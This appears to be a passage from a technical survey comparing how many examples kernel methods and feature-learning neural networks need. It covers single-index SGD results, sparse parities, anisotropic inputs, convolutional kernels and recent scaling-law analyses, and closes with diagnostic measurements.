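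*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) makes this argument rigorous for SGD that uses each example once. For errors of this form, SGD needs at least on the order of d log d examples, and slightly more than d log² d are enough. With d = 1,000, these are about 7,000 and 48,000 examples, ignoring constants, compared with about a million for the kernel. SGD uses almost all of its examples in the initial search for the direction.

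The lowest power of m in the expected error is called the information exponent. When this exponent is k ≥ 3, SGD needs d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For x_1³ − 3x_1 the exponent is 3, so SGD needs about d² examples and the kernel about d³. These results cover a single unit with the correct activation function, a much simpler model than an overparameterised network.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, studied a wider two-layer ReLU network. They trained it in three stages to learn a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions.

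1. Fit a linear function to the labels and subtract it.
2. Take one large gradient step on the hidden weights, with weight decay that exactly cancels their initial values. The new weights then consist only of the gradient. For a unit with initial weights w_j, the gradient is to leading order proportional to Hw_j, where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. The target does not change along irrelevant directions, so Hw_j lies in the space of relevant ones.
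3. Draw new random biases and train only the output weights.

The last stage is again a linear method with fixed features, but the features now depend mainly on r directions instead of d. The whole procedure needs on the order of d²r + dr^p examples, up to logarithmic factors. The following comparison with the kernel uses d = 1,000 and r = 1 and ignores constants.

| Degree p | Network | Kernel |
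|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^6 | 10^6 |
| 3 | 10^6 | 10^9 |
| 4 | 10^6 | 10^12 |

The theorem shows no advantage for quadratics because a single step has to locate the directions accurately. The useful part of the gradient is about 1/√d in size and its sampling error is about √(d/n), so n must be about d². The repeated small steps that Ben Arous and colleagues analysed need far fewer examples.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs are isotropic Gaussian and that H has rank r, so every relevant direction must appear in the average second derivative. The function x_1³ − 3x_1 fails this rank condition because its second derivative, 6x_1, averages to zero. Damian and colleagues argue that without the condition, some polynomials that depend on a single direction require at least d^(p/2) examples from any gradient-based learner. Their argument combines a theorem about learners that use only noisy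 averages of the data with a heuristic estimate of the noise.

Once the network has found the directions, it can learn a new polynomial of the same directions from about r^p examples, however large d is. This is one reason the kernel of a pretrained network can work much better than that of an untrained one.

### Parities and single neurons

In the sparse parity problem, each input is a string of d bits with values ±1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner doesn't know which k. The possible targets are uncorrelated, so n kernel functions can capture, on average, at most a fraction n/N of a target's squared norm, where N is the number of possible targets. This holds for any kernel chosen in advance, whether or not it is rotation invariant. For d = 100 and k = 3 there are 161,700 possible targets, so a kernel method needs at least about 81,000 examples to halve the average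 squared error. Checking every combination of three bits would almost always identify the correct one from thirty noise-free examples.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) found that several kinds of network learn small sparse parities with SGD in about d^O(k) steps, which is close to the known limit for algorithms that use only noisy averages. The training curves stay flat for a long time and then change abruptly, although the weights on the correct bits grow steadily during the plateau. This alone does not prove an advantage over kernels, because the constant in the exponent O(k) is unspecified and a kernel's requirement also grows as d^k. Vyas and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment on noisy products of two coordinates, in which the network outperformed both of its kernels.

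Kernels that use a finite number of random features also have limits that more data cannot remove. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) studies weighted sums of features drawn at random before training. It shows that such a sum can approximate a certain ReLU neuron with a squared error of at most 1/50 on Gaussian inputs only if the number of features or the size of their weights is exponential in the input dimension d. The neuron's weight vector has norm d², so unless its bias makes its output zero on almost all inputs, the output is large and an error of 1/50 is very strict. The theorem is about approximation and does not bound the number of training examples needed.

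Ghorbani and colleagues found a milder limit for linearised two-layer networks. If the width is well above the input dimension d but well below d², such a network can fit at most the quadratic part of a target, even with unlimited data. In simulations with 30 and 50 input dimensions, it could not beat the trivial predictor on a sum of cubic functions of the coordinates, although a network with hidden weights along the coordinate axes could.

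### When the inputs already point to the target

These separations assume that inputs vary equally in all directions, which photographs do not. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, analysed inputs with d_0 strong directions, whose variance is ρ times that of the others, and a target that depends only on the strong directions. The kernel then behaves as if the inputs had an effective dimension of

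d_eff = max(d_0, d/ρ),

and it needs a little more than d_eff^k examples to learn the degree-k part. For d = 1,024 and d_0 = 16, the requirement for quadratics changes as follows.

| Variance ratio ρ | Effective dimension | d_eff² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 8 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 64 | 16 | 256 |

At ρ = 64, the kernel performs about as well as it would if the 16 relevant directions were known in advance. As in the Hermite formula, high variance along a direction raises the eigenvalues of the polynomials that depend on that direction.

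The theorem assumes an infinitely differentiable kernel function, which excludes the ReLU NTK. In simulations with that kernel, however, the learning curves for different values of ρ nearly coincided once the sample size was rescaled by the effective dimension. The network's error also rose as ρ fell, though more slowly, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not explain this.

They then tested the idea on images. On the original Fashion-MNIST images, kernels and a two-layer network had similar accuracy. Adding noise to the high-frequency components of both training and test images made the inputs more isotropic, and the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's. A second test replaced the low-frequency part of each image with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance. This removed label information from the highest-variance directions without changing their variance. The kernels,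 including the NTK of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, again lost accuracy faster.

Anisotropic inputs therefore help a kernel only if the label depends on the high-variance directions. If the label depends on low-variance directions, polynomials in those directions have even smaller eigenvalues than they would with isotropic inputs of the same total variance.

### Building the structure into the architecture

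A convolutional kernel can avoid the parity problem if the relevant bits are neighbours. Consider 100 bits on a ring and a kernel that sums similarities between patches of five adjacent bits. This kernel can represent only combinations of 1,601 parities, including the constant, so slightly more than 1,601 noise-free examples should determine the target. If the three relevant bits are too far apart to fit in one patch, the kernel cannot represent their product at all.

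Li and colleagues review a theorem of this kind, in which interpolation with a convolutional kernel learns a product of neighbouring bits in high dimensions. The convolutional architecture reduces the number of examples needed because it was chosen to match the task. The kernel remains fixed, and the convolutional NTKs in the previous section still had worse scaling exponents than the networks they came from.

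### Letting the kernel change

The spectral equations remain useful when applied to a kernel that training has changed. Suppose that, in the quadratic example with 1,000 dimensions and 50,000 examples, training stretches the inputs by a factor of 3.4 along the hidden direction. The target's eigenvalue then grows by a factor of 3.4⁴, or about 134. By a rough calculation, the learned fraction rises from 6% to 90%, and the excess risk falls from 0.94 to about 0.01. The stretch leaves the decay exponent b unchanged, so an analysis that uses only b would not predict any of this improvement.

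Adaptive-kernel theories try to predict how training changes the kernel. Lavie and colleagues write that the spectral results for linear regression are also important under feature learning, with a kernel that adapts to the target replacing the fixed one. Any assumption about eigenvalue decay then has to hold for the adapted kernel, which depends on the labels as well as the architecture and the inputs. Li and colleagues propose a simplified model in which training can rotate and rescale the features. They present it as a way to formulate questions about feature learning and do not claim a guarantee for networks.

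### Scaling laws with learned features

Two recent analyses derive learning curves for shallow networks that learn features. Both assume power-law decay in the target rather than in the initial kernel.

Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, studied networks whose hidden units square their inputs. Such a network computes a quadratic function, described by a symmetric matrix S built from the hidden weights. The sum of the squared hidden weights is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of S, so weight decay favours solutions that use few directions. The target has a matrix of the same kind with eigenvalues proportional to i^(−γ), for some γ above 1/2. With noisy labels and well-chosen weight decay, the excess risk falls as

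(n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)).

For γ = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, this is 0.1, ignoring constants. A rotation-invariant kernel does not benefit from the target's decay, because all the quadratics share one eigenvalue. The excess risk for the two-layer ReLU kernel would be about 0.84, even without noise. If weight decay is too weak, the network overfits harmfully as n approaches d². The paper also derives the spectrum of the learned weights and relates parts of it to underfitting and overfitting. It obtains similar laws for diagonal networks, which compute linear functions with one pair of weights per input.

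Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, studied how well any method could learn a teacher, a network that generates the labels. The teacher has one hidden layer of k units, with k proportional to d, and its output weights decay as i^(−β), with β above 1/2. As n grows, the units become learnable one at a time, each abruptly. About (n/d)^(1/(2β)) units are learnable at a given n, and each adds an error of order d/n. The total error is therefore of order n^(−1+1/(2β)) until all k units are learnable, and then falls as 1/n.

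The exponents in the two papers agree when γ = β and have the same form as the exponent in the minimax rate for kernels. If a target's squared coefficients decay as i^(−2β), then sb = 2β − 1, and the minimax rate n^(−sb/(sb+1)) becomes n^(−1+1/(2β)). In the new results n/d replaces n, because learning a direction takes about d examples, whereas learning the coefficient of a known eigenfunction takes about one. The directions no longer have to be eigenfunctions of the initial kernel.

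| Analysis | What decays as a power law | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-kernel bounds | Eigenvalues of the initial kernel, with a source condition on the target | Kernel regime |
| Defilippis and colleagues | The target's own spectrum; the learned weights' spectrum is a result | Quadratic or diagonal networks, isotropic Gaussian inputs |
| Nguyen and Barbier | The teacher's output weights | One-hidden-layer teacher, isotropic Gaussian inputs, activations with no degree-2 part |

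Both derivations are partly heuristic, though simulations support them. Defilippis and colleagues analyse the minimum of the regularised training loss but do not show how gradient descent reaches it. Nguyen and Barbier analyse an ideal Bayesian learner that knows the teacher's activation and output weights. They also used Adam, a common variant of SGD, to train ordinary networks on data from a teacher with 100 units and 200-dimensional inputs. Networks close to the predicted best width followed the two exponents up to a small gap. With 40,000 examples, a network as wide as the teacher overfitted directions that the data could not determine, and a narrower network did better. Neither analysis covers deep networks or real images, and neither paper measures β or γ for such data.

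### Measurements that suggest feature learning will matter

A first step is to use the learning-curve equations to predict the kernel's error at the available sample size, then compare that error with the label noise. If the predicted excess risk is small, learned features can improve little on the kernel. If it is large, much of the target lies in modes that the kernel cannot learn from this much data. A network may still do no better, since the target may have no simpler structure for it to exploit.

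One can look for such structure directly. Rescale the inputs to have mean zero and equal variance in all directions, subtract a linear fit from the labels, and compute the matrix

(1/n) Σ y_i (x_i x_iᵀ − I).

For Gaussian inputs, this estimates H, the average second-derivative matrix in the theorem of Damian and colleagues. A few eigenvalues far from the rest indicate that the label depends on a few directions. In the quadratic example with 50,000 examples, the hidden direction has an eigenvalue of about 1.4, while noise produces eigenvalues up to about 0.3. The direction is therefore easy to detect, although the kernel learns only 6% of the target from the same data. Real inputs are not Gaussian and can themselves produce large eigenvalues, so the calculation needs to be repeated with shuffled labels for comparison. Finding no large eigenvalues is inconclusive, because some targets that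 depend on few directions, such as x_1³ − 3x_1 and three-bit parities, do not produce them.

The next step is to compare these directions with the principal components of the original inputs. A fixed kernel may be enough if the label depends mainly on high-variance components, but a network can improve more on the kernel if the label depends on a few low-variance ones. One way to check this on images is to retrain both models after weakening the link between variance and label, as in the noise experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues.

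Applying the same random rotation to every input can separate the effect of architecture from that of feature learning. The rotation leaves the predictions of a fully connected NTK exactly unchanged but destroys the local structure that a convolutional kernel uses. If the convolutional kernel then loses its advantage, that advantage came from the architecture. Any further gap between the convolutional network and its own kernel on the original images has to come from training.

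A short training run can also help detect feature learning, if it uses the learning rate and output scale intended for the full run. One sign is that the first-layer weights grow along a few input directions. A flat loss curve is not evidence against feature learning, since the networks in Barak's parity experiments made progress long before their loss fell.
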